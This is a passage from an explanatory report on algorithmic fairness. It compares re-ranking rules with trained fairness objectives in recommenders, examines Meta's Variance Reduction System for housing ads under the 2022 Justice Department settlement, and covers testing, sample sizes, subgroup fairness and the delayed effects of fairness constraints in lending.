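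Re-ranked lists look much fairer than lists from trained objectives. The Gini index is 0 when every category gets equal exposure and close to 1 when one category gets nearly everything. For lists of ten games, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 with re-ranking and from 0.67 to 0.75 with trained objectives. The re-ranking method with the most even exposure kept 93% of the original lists' quality, and another re-ranking method kept 99.8% with a Gini index of 0.44.

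However, the two kinds of method started from different base models, and the results don't include either base model without a fairness method, so some of the difference may come from the base models. The accuracy figures also measure different things. Those for the trained models compare lists with what users chose, while those for re-ranking compare them with the original list. Xu and colleagues say they are not trying to compare models. The results are a reason to try re-ranking first, but weak evidence that it is better.

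They also tested three language models, Llama 3, Qwen2 and Mistral, which ranked games by title and received written instructions to be fair. The language models spread exposure more evenly than most of the trained recommenders on lists of 20, but not on lists of ten. Their nDCG on lists of ten was about 0.03, against 0.27 to 0.32 for the trained recommenders, so their lists would have contained little that users wanted. Picking games at random would also spread exposure well, so a fairness score is not useful without an accuracy score. These language models are several generations old and had no training for the task, so the result is a poor guide to current ones.

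### Costs and control

Neither approach has a clear advantage in accuracy. LinkedIn's rule and Google's objective both left business results about the same. In CP-FairRank's tests, average list quality hardly changed, but some users' lists lost most of their quality. The loss of accuracy depends mainly on how far apart the groups' scores are. If the small sellers' kettles scored 0.30 lower than the large sellers' instead of 0.05, strict alternation would reduce exposure-weighted relevance by 3.9% instead of 0.4%.

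A fixed rule is clearly better for control. Anyone can check LinkedIn's minimum by counting the places in a single list, which is impossible with Google's average. But because the rule is exact, a wrong target share will make every list wrong in the same direction.

**Retraining.** Li and colleagues note that changing a trained objective, or the type of model, may require retraining. LinkedIn chose re-ranking partly because one component could serve many models. Its system also removes some candidates after the model has scored them, such as people who already work at the recruiter's company, and this could upset a balance achieved in training. However, the software must repeat the re-ranking for every search, and this takes longer with more candidates. Google's method needs a continuing supply of random pairs, so it sometimes shows users items that the model would have placed lower.

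**New items.** A seller's first kettle has no clicks, so a model can score it only from its price, description and similar facts. A rule can reserve a place for it immediately, but doesn't help choose which of fifty new kettles should get that place. Published tests provide little evidence on this. Li and colleagues, like Kheya and colleagues, follow the common practice of dropping items with fewer than five recorded interactions, which removes most new ones before the test begins. Xu and colleagues' package covers only a single round of recommendations, so it cannot detect whether a method that looks fair at first later worsens the feedback loop.

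### Using both

One reason to combine a rule with training is that re-ranking can only rearrange the candidates the model supplies. If the model's first hundred kettles include none from small sellers, no rule applied afterwards can show one. Training the model to score small sellers more fairly also reduces the loss from applying the rule. In the example above, if the 0.30 gap in scores came from missing clicks and training reduced it to the true 0.05, the loss from alternation would be a tenth as large. The rule then addresses the unfairness that remains after training. Geyik and colleagues describe their re-ranking as a "fail-safe" that complements efforts to reduce bias in the data or during training.

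The evidence for combining a fairness rule with a trained fairness objective is weaker than the argument for it. *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (2026) replaces users' ratings with percentiles before training, which significantly improved fairness while preserving accuracy. It then re-ranks the corrected models' lists. This is close to the combination, but the first step corrects the data without changing the training objective. A direct test would compare four versions of one recommender: one with neither method, one with a trained objective, one with a rule, and one with both. A marketplace could run that test on its own traffic in a few weeks, and should do so before adopting both.

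### What a single fairness score hides

All these comparisons depend on measures of fairness that have been criticized. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, found that researchers often adopt measures without checking how they behave. Some measures have a best score that no real set of lists can reach. Others cannot be calculated in certain cases, such as when they require division by zero, and at least one can rate results as fair whatever the system does.

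Li and colleagues criticize the habit of reporting one number. They use the generalized entropy index, a family of measures from welfare economics with an adjustable setting α. The index reacts most to providers with very little exposure at α = 0, and to those with a great deal at α = 2. Suppose two methods divide exposure among ten sellers. Method 1 gives one seller 1% of the average exposure, Method 2 gives one seller three times the average, and both split the rest equally among the other nine.

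| | Method 1: one seller nearly invisible | Method 2: one seller dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Index at α = 0 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Index at α = 2 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Lower values are fairer, so Method 2 is fairer at α = 0 and Method 1 is fairer at α = 2. Li and colleagues compared eight fairness methods, four trained and four based on re-ranking, on data about games, video-game products and beers, and often found such reversals. A company can therefore make its preferred method look fairer by choosing the measure after seeing the results.

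A measure of total inequality can also hide which group of sellers is losing exposure and whether a re-ranking has helped them. If each of the ten kettles comes from a different seller, every order has the same total inequality, because the ten places carry the same ten amounts of exposure whichever seller fills them. At α = 2, the index is 0.104 for both the original list and strict alternation. But the index can be divided exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. Inequality between large and small sellers makes up 43% of the total in the original list and 6% under alternation.

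The index also has weaknesses. At α = 0, a seller with no exposure would make it infinite, so Li and colleagues add a trillionth of the average exposure to everyone's. If one seller in ten has no exposure, the index is then about 2.7, but adding a millionth instead would give about 1.3. The choice of constant can therefore double the reported unfairness in the cases that matter most to small sellers. In its standard form, the index also treats equal exposure as ideal, even for kettles that nobody wants. Designers who prefer exposure in proportion to merit can first divide each seller's exposure by a target, but they need an estimate of merit that does not come from clicks on the old ranking.

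## Meta's housing ads: a trained system held to a fixed target

Companies that make their recommendations fairer usually pick their own measure of fairness and target. But for housing ads in the United States, a legal settlement fixed the measure for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and led to binding targets. Meta trained a system to meet them.

### The 2022 settlement

The US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act on June 21, 2022, and filed an agreed settlement the same day. It was the first federal suit to challenge algorithmic bias under that law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The complaint covered targeting options based on protected traits, a tool that found people resembling an advertiser's customers, and ad delivery, the stage at which Meta's algorithms select which members of the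 advertiser's chosen audience see the ad. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum according to the U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case.

Sapiezynski and colleagues found that withholding gender from the lookalike tool barely reduced its skew. The 2022 settlement ended the tool's use for housing ads and, for ad delivery, regulated results instead of inputs.

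The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) did not set the size of the targets. If the two sides did not agree on them by December, the whole agreement would lapse. In the meantime, Meta reported its new system's test results every month. The targets therefore probably reflect what the system could achieve at least as much as what anyone thought was fair.

### Eligible and delivered

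An impression is one display of an ad. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the ad impressions that this audience received in those 30 days. Its delivery ratio is its share of the impressions of the ad in question. The variance, which is not the variance of statistics textbooks, is

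variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the eligible ratios are 0.5 for men and 0.5 for women, and the delivery ratios are 0.4 and 0.6. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. For race, the sum covers four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other.

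According to Meta's technical paper on the system, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which fairness criterion the measure resembles depends on how one interprets the advertiser's targeting. The measure is close to equal opportunity if fitting the targeting means that a person qualifies for the ad, but closer to demographic parity if the targeting is only a rough guess at who might be interested.

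The baseline also includes existing differences in how many ads people see and whom advertisers target. Suppose an audience consists of 100 men who each saw 200 ads last month and 100 women who each saw 300. The eligible ratios are then 0.4 and 0.6, so an ad shown equally often to men and women has a variance of 0.1. If a landlord uploads a list of customers who are nearly all white, the baseline is nearly all white too, so the measure covers only the skew that Meta's delivery adds.

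It also doesn't cover combinations of traits, as Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*. If an eligible audience were made up equally of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, an ad shown only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers, would have zero variance for both gender and race.

The two sides reported their targets to the court in January 2023, in a letter from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023). Meta had until the end of 2023 to bring gender variance to at most 10% for 91.7% of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions, and race variance to at most 10% for 81.0% of them, starting from 82.6% and 72.2% in April. There were separate targets for a 5% limit and for all ads with at least 300 impressions.

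These fixed targets applied to Meta's housing ads as a whole, so up to 8.3% of the larger ads could exceed the gender limit by any amount. If Meta missed a target, it had to explain the failure and propose a remedy, but it faced no automatic penalty. After two failures in a row, the dispute could go to court.

### How the system adjusts bids

Meta calls its answer the Variance Reduction System. It works through the auction that decides which ad a person sees. Each competing ad has a total bid, made up of what the impression is worth to the advertiser and a score for the ad's quality, and the highest total wins. The system changes the first part:

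total bid = advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality score

Suppose a housing ad has an advertiser's bid of 4 and a quality score of 2, and its strongest rival has a total of 7. The housing ad loses by 6 to 7. With a multiplier of 1.5, its total is 8 and it wins. For each housing ad, the system repeats this cycle:

1. After a set number of impressions, software counts how many went to each group, adds random noise to the counts and compares the shares with the eligible ratios.
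2. When the ad next competes for somebody's attention, a trained module called the controller receives two things. One is whether each group has had too many or too few impressions so far. The other is a numerical summary of the person's activity, made without gender or race as an input.
3. One controller for gender and another for race each choose whether to raise the bid. If they disagree, the system does not raise it.
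4. The auction runs with the adjusted bid, and the new impressions go into the next count.

Timmaraju and colleagues tested a version that only raises bids and a version that lowers every bid it does not raise. The second version apparently lowers the bid when the controllers disagree. If each controller independently signalled a raise half the time, the system would raise a quarter of the bids and lower the rest. In past auctions, the upward multiplier would have moved a housing ad to the top about 40% of the time, while the downward one would have moved it to the bottom about 85% of the time. So the second version seems better at withholding an ad from an overserved group than at delivering it to an underserved one.

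### Learning from group totals

The controller never receives any individual's gender or race, even in training. Its reward for a whole batch of impressions is the number that went to underserved groups minus the number that went to overserved ones, plus noise. If women have had too few impressions and the next batch of 100 goes to 60 women and 40 men, the reward is 60 − 40 = 20 before the noise is added.

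A neural network is trained to split that total between the people in the batch. It gives each person a value, and training adjusts the network until the values in each batch add up to roughly the reward. One batch reveals very little about any one person, but over many batches, people whose activity resembles that of most women appear more often in batches with high rewards. If training goes well, a person's value comes close to the chance that they belong to the underserved group minus the chance that they belong to the overserved one. For somebody who is 80% likely to be a woman, the value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the controller raises the bid.

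The same difference between two probabilities appears in the formula for the best decision rule that does not use group membership as an input. The system does not receive people's groups either, and it works only as far as it can infer them from behaviour. Meta (2023) comes close to acknowledging this when it describes the noise as a way to stop the system from learning individuals' traits "with high fidelity".

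The controller is fixed after training, but it receives updated counts, so the system can react when delivery of a particular ad drifts towards one group. A penalty in the loss cannot do this after launch. Timmaraju and colleagues class the system as post-processing, although its controller is trained with a fairness reward.

### How Meta estimates race

Meta takes gender from users' profiles. It does not ask American users their race, so it estimates race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census statistics on surnames and places. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a certain ZIP code is home to 0.03% of all Black Americans and 0.01% of all white Americans. Then someone with that surname and ZIP code has a 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 75% probability of being Black.

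Meta assigns a person to a group if the probability exceeds 50%. If 100 impressions were shown to people like this one, Meta would count them all as shown to Black users, although about 25 would have gone to white users. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed the system for the settlement, found that the measured variance is sensitive to this threshold but accepted 50% as standard practice.

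The noise matters most for small ads. The software adds fresh noise to every batch, so the total noise grows with the square root of the number of batches, while the count grows in proportion to the number of batches. An ad with a quarter as many batches therefore has twice as much noise relative to its count.

### Meta's results and the reviewer's

In a two-week trial on Meta's platforms, Timmaraju and colleagues found that the version that both raises and lowers bids cut the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for race. The version that only raises bids cut it by 54% for gender and 30% for race. Simulations had predicted larger reductions, partly because the simulator did not reproduce the live auction exactly.

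Meta proposed Guidehouse as reviewer, the Justice Department consented, and Meta pays Guidehouse's fees. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (March 2024) covers the first four months under the final targets. Guidehouse's October report with the same title covers May to August 2024.

| Housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Target | Sept.–Dec. 2023 | May–Aug. 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
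| Gender variance at most 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Gender variance at most 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Race variance at most 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Race variance at most 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods, and by wider margins in the second. Guidehouse applied the agreed formula to totals that Meta supplied, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. This is limited confirmation, because Guidehouse relied on Meta's totals and had no data on individual users. To check the earlier steps, it invented ten million users and 10,000 ads and ran them through parts of the process.

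The review found a fault in how Meta samples users to estimate each eligible audience. In late 2023, about one sample in ten contained fewer than three quarters of the users requested. Guidehouse calculated that the effect was too small to change the review's conclusion, although the smallest margin in that period was only 1.2 points, for race among all ads with at least 300 impressions.

### What the targets allow

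Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could meet these targets without giving more people a chance to see housing ads. The variance is calculated from impressions, not from the number of people who see an ad. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, its gender variance is zero as long as the eligible ratios for men and women are equal.

The targets also count every ad equally, whether it had 2,000 impressions or two million, so Meta could in principle meet them by treating only the smaller ads. Imana and colleagues estimated how many impressions this would leave out, using about 33,000 American political ads from 2024 with 1.3 billion impressions in total. They assumed that impressions are distributed across housing ads in a similar way. The race target exempts 19% of ads, and if those were the largest 19%, they would account for 79% of all impressions.

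There is no evidence that Meta does this. Ads with more than 1,000 impressions have met the limits more often than the wider set that includes smaller ads, as one would expect if the system simply works better with more data. But this comparison doesn't separate ads with thousands of impressions from those with millions. Guidehouse receives the counts for each ad, so it could check, and Imana and colleagues recommend that it do so.

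Finally, the settlement does not require Meta to maintain the total number of impressions. Meta could reduce variance by showing an ad less often to the group that used to see it most, with no gain for anyone else. Imana and colleagues looked for this kind of levelling down.

### Paired campaigns

The researchers bought each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once undeclared. Because Meta may reject an undeclared housing ad, they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services instead. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and contained equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Meta does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers took Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, and inferred viewers'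 race from their location.

Six ads, two traits and three audiences for each gave 36 pairs, 18 for race and 18 for gender. For race, the variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. Gender needed less correction, since the variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the ads' average delivery with the system on. This is somewhat circular because it assumes that the system meets its target on average. But a separate estimate, based on how many of the listed voters Meta could match to accounts, gave nearly the same ratios, so the finding is probably sound.

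With the system on, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. Advertisers paid the extra cost, and Meta does not tell them how its adjustments affected their campaigns.

The researchers also compared reach by group for a hair product that Meta would otherwise have advertised mostly to Black women. In four of six comparisons, the ad reached fewer people in both groups. In a fifth, reach fell heavily in one group without a matching gain in the other. This is direct evidence of levelling down in a working system, though it comes from six small campaigns for one product. The two ads in each pair also ran on different audiences, where competition from other advertisers may have differed, and declaring an ad as housing might change its delivery in ways unrelated to the system. Neither problem easily explains why reach fell on average across 36 pairs.

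### The same system without a binding target

Meta extended the system to job and credit ads in October 2023 (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*). The settlement did not require the extension, and its targets do not apply to those ads.

Imana and colleagues ran the hair ad again under each label. Black users received 43–44% of its impressions when it was declared as a housing ad, close to their estimated eligible ratio of 42%. They received 55–60% when it was declared as a job or credit ad, and 60–65% when nothing was declared. The variance under the job and credit labels stayed above 10%.

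This result comes from one ad run on three audiences, so it cannot show how the system treats job and credit ads in general. I still find it the most informative in the study. Meta describes the same system for housing, job and credit ads, but the system came close to the baseline only where a court could enforce a numerical target, so the training objective alone did not determine how fair the delivery was.

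### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues then tried a much simpler rule. They split the $20 equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the combined results with a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system, again in 36 pairs. In the vast majority of comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. The rule is also easy to understand, and an advertiser can check from the bill that it was followed.

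The researchers acknowledge that equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions. If an impression costs 1.5 times as much for women as for men, equal spending gives women 40% of the impressions. When the eligible audience is half women and half men, the variance is 0.1, which is the settlement's limit. Spending 60% of the money on women would equalize impressions, but someone must first measure the prices and then keep tracking them.

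The comparison also favours splitting because the researchers knew each voter's race and gender from public records, while Meta's controller has to estimate them from behaviour. Group-specific thresholds beat blind fairness training for much the same reason. Meta bars housing advertisers from targeting by gender, so it would have to split the budget itself. Imana and colleagues suggest that it could use the race estimates it already makes. But Meta would then have to sort individual users by estimated race, which it designed its system to avoid. It would also be openly using a protected trait to decide who sees a housing ad, which is suspect under discrimination law.

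The test shows that an audience can be balanced without the extra cost of Meta's system. Splitting may still cost more than ordinary delivery, since the test compared it only with Meta's system. A smaller change would be to keep the system and require that total reach not fall.

### After June 27, 2026

Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. A search found no public statement from Meta or the Justice Department about what has happened since, including whether Meta still applies the system to housing ads and with what targets. Meta had promised to post the reviewer's reports on its website as they came out, but as of July 2026 the latest update was from December 2023. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists no report on any period after August 2024.

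The settlement bound Meta only during its term, and the court docket showed no extension as of November 2025. Unless the two sides later agreed to extend it, Meta no longer has to meet the targets, although the Fair Housing Act still applies. The job and credit ads are the best available clue to what may follow, and they suggest that Meta can keep the system running but correct much less.

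## Testing a system and watching it after launch

Meta had an outside reviewer and a court to check its results. Most organizations have to test their own systems, and the tests for fixed rules differ from those for trained objectives.

### Two tests for a rule, fresh data for an objective

A fixed rule needs separate tests for whether the software follows it and whether following it produces the result people wanted.

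The first test checks whether the code follows the rule. For a blindness rule that bars the system from using a customer's first language, a tester changes the language on stored claims and runs them again. If none of 1,000 decisions changes, the tester can be 95% confident that changing the language would alter the decision on fewer than 0.3% of similar claims.

The second test is whether the desk now pays valid claims from both groups at similar rates. With a blindness rule, the refund desk would pass the first test perfectly and fail the second by 24 points. Stricter enforcement would not help, so the shop would need a different rule. If the gap closes even though the code is faulty, something other than the rule closed it, and it may reopen. The surest way to tell whether a rule caused an improvement is to apply it to a random half of cases, as LinkedIn did with its recruiters.

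Testers can't check a trained objective in a single decision, so they have to measure averages. They need claims that weren't used to train the model or choose λ, and a confidence interval around the gap between groups. They also need to repeat the test after every retraining, because a new model can be as accurate as the old one and still treat a group worse. A quick first check is to run both versions on the same claims and look at where they disagree. If the new version refuses 30 of B's valid claims that the old one paid, and pays only five that the old one refused, the shop should investigate before releasing it.

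### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the desk wrongly refuses 6% of A's valid claims and 9% of B's. A standard formula gives the number of valid claims needed from each group to detect the difference:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.0819) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,200

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of a false alarm when the groups are equal. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real gap of this size. With 300 valid claims per group, the test would miss the gap about 70% of the time, so a report of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that no such gap exists. Even with 1,200 per group and identical measured rates, the true gap could plausibly be as large as two percentage points.

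If 39% of B's claims are valid, the shop has to investigate about 3,100 of them, chosen at random, to find 1,200 valid ones.

Smaller gaps and smaller groups make testing harder. Detecting a difference between wrongful refusal rates of 6% and 7.5% takes about 4,400 valid claims per group. If a group sends 2% of all valid claims, a random sample would need 60,000 valid claims to include 1,200 from that group, so the shop should sample the group more heavily. If the group has sent only 100 valid claims, the test can reliably detect a problem only if the desk wrongly refuses around 15% or more of them. Staff can still read all 100, which may reveal a cause that an average would hide.

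### When each group passes and the combinations fail

Suppose the desk wrongly refuses these shares of valid claims, and the four combinations of language and age are equally common:

| | Under 50 | 50 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Group B | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Both groups | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The desk passes a test by language and a test by age, yet older first-language writers and younger second-language writers lose three times as many valid claims as everyone else. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) called this problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party. It can arise without bad intent, since they found similar violations after applying standard learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports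 that later experiments found the same problem with common fairness methods, including reweighting, adversarial training and adjustments after training.

Testing every combination of traits soon becomes impractical. Five yes-or-no traits produce 32 combinations. At 1,200 valid claims per group, testing them all would require about 38,000 valid claims, even if every combination were equally common. Running 20 independent tests at the 5% level also creates a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, and correcting for this raises the requirement to about 2,300 valid claims per group.

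Kearns and colleagues search for the subgroup that a model treats worst. In effect, an auditor trains a second model to predict, from protected attributes alone, whom the first model treats unfavourably. If the second model succeeds, the people it picks out form a subgroup worth investigating. The researchers prove that this search can be computationally intractable in the worst case, but ordinary regression worked well enough for them to audit and train models on crime data with 18 protected attributes.

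One measure of subgroup fairness multiplies a subgroup's gap by its share of the population. This keeps the data needed for testing manageable, but a 20-point gap for 1% of customers counts the same as a 0.4-point gap for half of them. A designer who cares about small groups should also look at the unweighted gaps.

The search for unfairly treated subgroups needs limits, because any imperfect model is unfair to the "group" made up of everyone it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues compare defining a group this way to overfitting. The auditor should decide in advance which traits can define a group, and use fresh cases to check any subgroup the model seems to treat unfairly.

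### Customers change

A test can also go out of date before it is finished. If group B sends 100 valid claims a month, collecting 1,200 takes a year, and in that time the shop may start selling new products or attract different customers. The shop also needs quicker measures that do not depend on knowing which claims were valid, such as the number of claims from each group, their scores and the share it pays. A sudden change in any of these is a good reason to run the full test early, though it does not prove unfairness.

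People also adapt to a rule they know. If the shop announces that it pays at once when a customer sends a photo of the damage, more customers with valid claims will send photos. But some people will send photos of kettles they broke themselves, so a photo becomes weaker evidence. Customers who struggle to read the policy may learn about the photo rule later than others, which could widen the gap between groups even though the code works as before.

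In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate loan applicants who stop applying after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happened to their peers. Approval rates count only people who apply, so they can improve because the people a lender treated worst have stopped applying.

*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) mentions periodic retraining as a common response when decisions change the data. But if the shop never investigates refused claims, the new model learns only from the outcomes of claims the old model approved. Investigating a small random sample of refusals prevents this and also provides data for the fairness test.

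### When a fairness constraint harms the group it protects

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, examine what a loan does to the borrower. They assume that a credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

which is positive only if p is above two thirds. In one of their settings, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it makes money only if p is above 0.8. Loans to people between these two figures help the borrowers on average but cost the bank money. Below two thirds, both lose.

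Suppose a small group makes up a tenth of the bank's applicants. Of every 100 members, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 20% chance. In the large group, 60 of every 100 have a 90% chance and 40 have a 70% chance. The bank maximizes its profit under each policy:

| Policy | Large group given loans | Small group given loans | Average score change, small group |
|---|---|---|---|
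| Profit only | 60% | 20% | +10.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 60% | 36% | +11.7 |
| Demographic parity | 60% | 60% | −9.0 |

Under demographic parity, the bank raises the small group's approval rate because cutting the large group's would lose it too many profitable loans. A third of its loans to the small group then go to people who will probably default, and these people lose an average of 105 points each. Under equal opportunity, the bank does not lend to them.

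Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in American credit scores from 2003. Demographic parity lowered the average score of black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when the ratio was ten to one. Neither equal opportunity nor maximizing profit alone lowered it in either case. But they also prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, so equal opportunity is not safe everywhere.

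Replacing the strict constraint with a penalty led to the same qualitative findings, so a designer cannot avoid this problem by choosing a trained objective over a fixed rule. Liu and colleagues instead suggest raising the group's scores as much as possible within a limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would lend to 40% of the small group if the limit allowed, and the average score would rise by 12 points.

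The model covers a single round of lending and treats a refusal as harmless. In the model, fairness criteria are more likely to help a group if the bank underestimates how many of the group's members would repay. The warning applies most to loans and other decisions where a "yes" can hurt the person who gets it, and less to decisions such as refunds, which do not leave a customer in debt.

### What later work found

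Later studies do not support a general conclusion for or against fairness constraints. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* quotes a 2020 paper, which concluded that the same constraint "can have opposite impact depending on the underlying problem scenarios".

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, found cases in which more fairness also benefits the lender. They simulated 500,000 applicants using the same credit data and gave fairness, defined as priority to the worst-off group, a weight between 0 and 1. When repayment raised a score by 75 points, for every weight below about 0.19 there was a higher weight that, after one round, did at least as well on both the lender's losses and fairness, and better on one of them. But when they penalized the gap between groups instead, the lender's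 losses were lowest with no weight on fairness, because the penalty also led the lender to refuse more white applicants.

In another of their simulations, scores could only fall. As the fairness weight rose, more black applicants got loans and defaulted, which made them less qualified. The lender's accuracy then improved because more of its later refusals counted as correct. An organization that watches only accuracy after launch could mistake this harm for success.

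*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) modeled 12,000 men and 12,000 women over thousands of rounds of lending. A lender trained for equal opportunity met that criterion early. The weight on the fairness penalty, which adjusted automatically, then fell to its minimum, and the lender went back to pursuing profit. The final wealth gap between men and women was 1,087, close to the 1,181 under a lender with no fairness goal. The share of women who received a loan in each training period fell from a peak of 5–7% to 1.8%, as women gradually stopped applying. Penalizing the wealth gap directly reduced it to 47 and kept two thirds of the maximum profit.

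However, defaulting has no consequences for the borrower in this simulator, so the harm that Liu and colleagues describe cannot occur. The result is a good reason to measure outcomes and track who applies, but it does little to justify lending more freely.

Aiming for long-term fairness can also mean accepting unfairness at first. In a simulation in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023), the groups' loan rates differed widely for about 20 steps before they came close together. A system still needs testing after the groups reach equality. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) finds that, in its model, chance alone can drive equal groups apart again.

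Simulations can mislead when their assumptions are wrong, so an organization should also record what happens to people after a decision. The method in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* can use such data to limit long-term harm with high confidence, without needing a formula for how decisions affect people. For recommendations, *Fair ranking* (2022) notes that tests on stored data do not always predict live or long-term results. A marketplace should therefore try a new ranking on a small share of its traffic and keep measuring sellers' exposure for months.

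### Measuring without group data

A fairly accurate estimate of group membership can still give a misleading test result. Suppose 5% of customers belong to group B and the rest to group A, and software labels 95% of each group correctly. Among 1,000 customers, it correctly labels about 48 of the 50 members of B, but it also labels about 48 of the 950 members of A as B, so half the people it labels as B are actually in A.

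If the true rates of wrongful refusal are 6% for A and 9% for B, the measured rate for the estimated B group is about 7.5%. The measured gap is half the real one, so detecting it takes about 4,400 valid claims per group instead of 1,200. If the software's mistakes are unrelated to the decisions, the shop can correct for them by doubling the measured gap.

But the mistakes are often related to the decisions. Suppose the software guesses a customer's group from clumsy wording. Half of B's customers write clumsily and lose 12% of their valid claims. The other half write fluently and lose 6%, as all of A's customers do. The software labels only the clumsy writers as B, so it reports a gap of six points when the true gap is three, and doubling the reported gap would make the error worse.

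The shop can find out which situation it is in by asking a sample of customers for their first language and comparing the answers with the estimates. It should make answering voluntary and keep the answers away from the refund system. The check is imperfect because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. The shop could instead send test messages that make the same claim in different ways, as the chatbot audits did. This requires no data about real customers.

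### Choosing a metric until one passes

The original refund desk refuses far more of B's valid claims than of A's, but its owner could still publish an impressive fairness report by including only calibration, precision and overall error rates, which are equal or nearly equal for the two groups.

The same error rates can also look different depending on how they are compared. If a desk wrongly refuses 1% of A's valid claims and 3% of B's, the gap is two points, but B's customers are three times as likely to lose money they are owed. The desk pays 99% of A's valid claims and 97% of B's, so the ratio of B's payment rate to A's is 0.98. Than prefers ratios of losses because a difference can hide disproportionate harm when failures are rare, but sets a minimum for the denominator because tiny fluctuations can dominate a ratio of two very small rates.

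The best protection is to write down the criterion, the groups, the largest acceptable gap, the sample size and the test period before anyone sees the results. These choices can still be poor. Meta's agreed measure, for example, counted impressions and ignored how many people saw an ad. Staff can try out a metric beforehand on invented results, some plainly fair and some plainly unfair. If they later find a better metric, they should report it alongside the original.

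### Warning signs and responses

| Fixed rule: warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| A decision breaks the rule | Repair the code and review earlier decisions |
| Every decision obeys the rule, but the gap remains | Look for proxies and for cases that never reach the rule, then change the rule |
| An exception affects mostly one group | Justify it or remove it |
| The evidence that the rule relies on predicts less than it used to | Measure its value again and reset the cut-off |
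| A group gets more favourable decisions but ends up worse off | Stop expanding approvals at the point where they begin to harm people, and set a target for outcomes |

| Trained objective: warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The gap is larger on fresh cases than in training | Delay the release and collect more cases from the small groups |
| The confidence interval extends beyond the permitted gap | Treat the result as undecided and collect more data |
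| The gap closed because the better-off group lost | Require that no group's rate may fall |
| Retraining changes many decisions for one group | Keep the old version until staff can explain the change |
| The model meets its target while fewer people from one group apply | Contact people who left, and measure outcomes for the whole group |
| The model passes only on a metric that someone chose after seeing the results | Report the original metric and repeat the test on new data |
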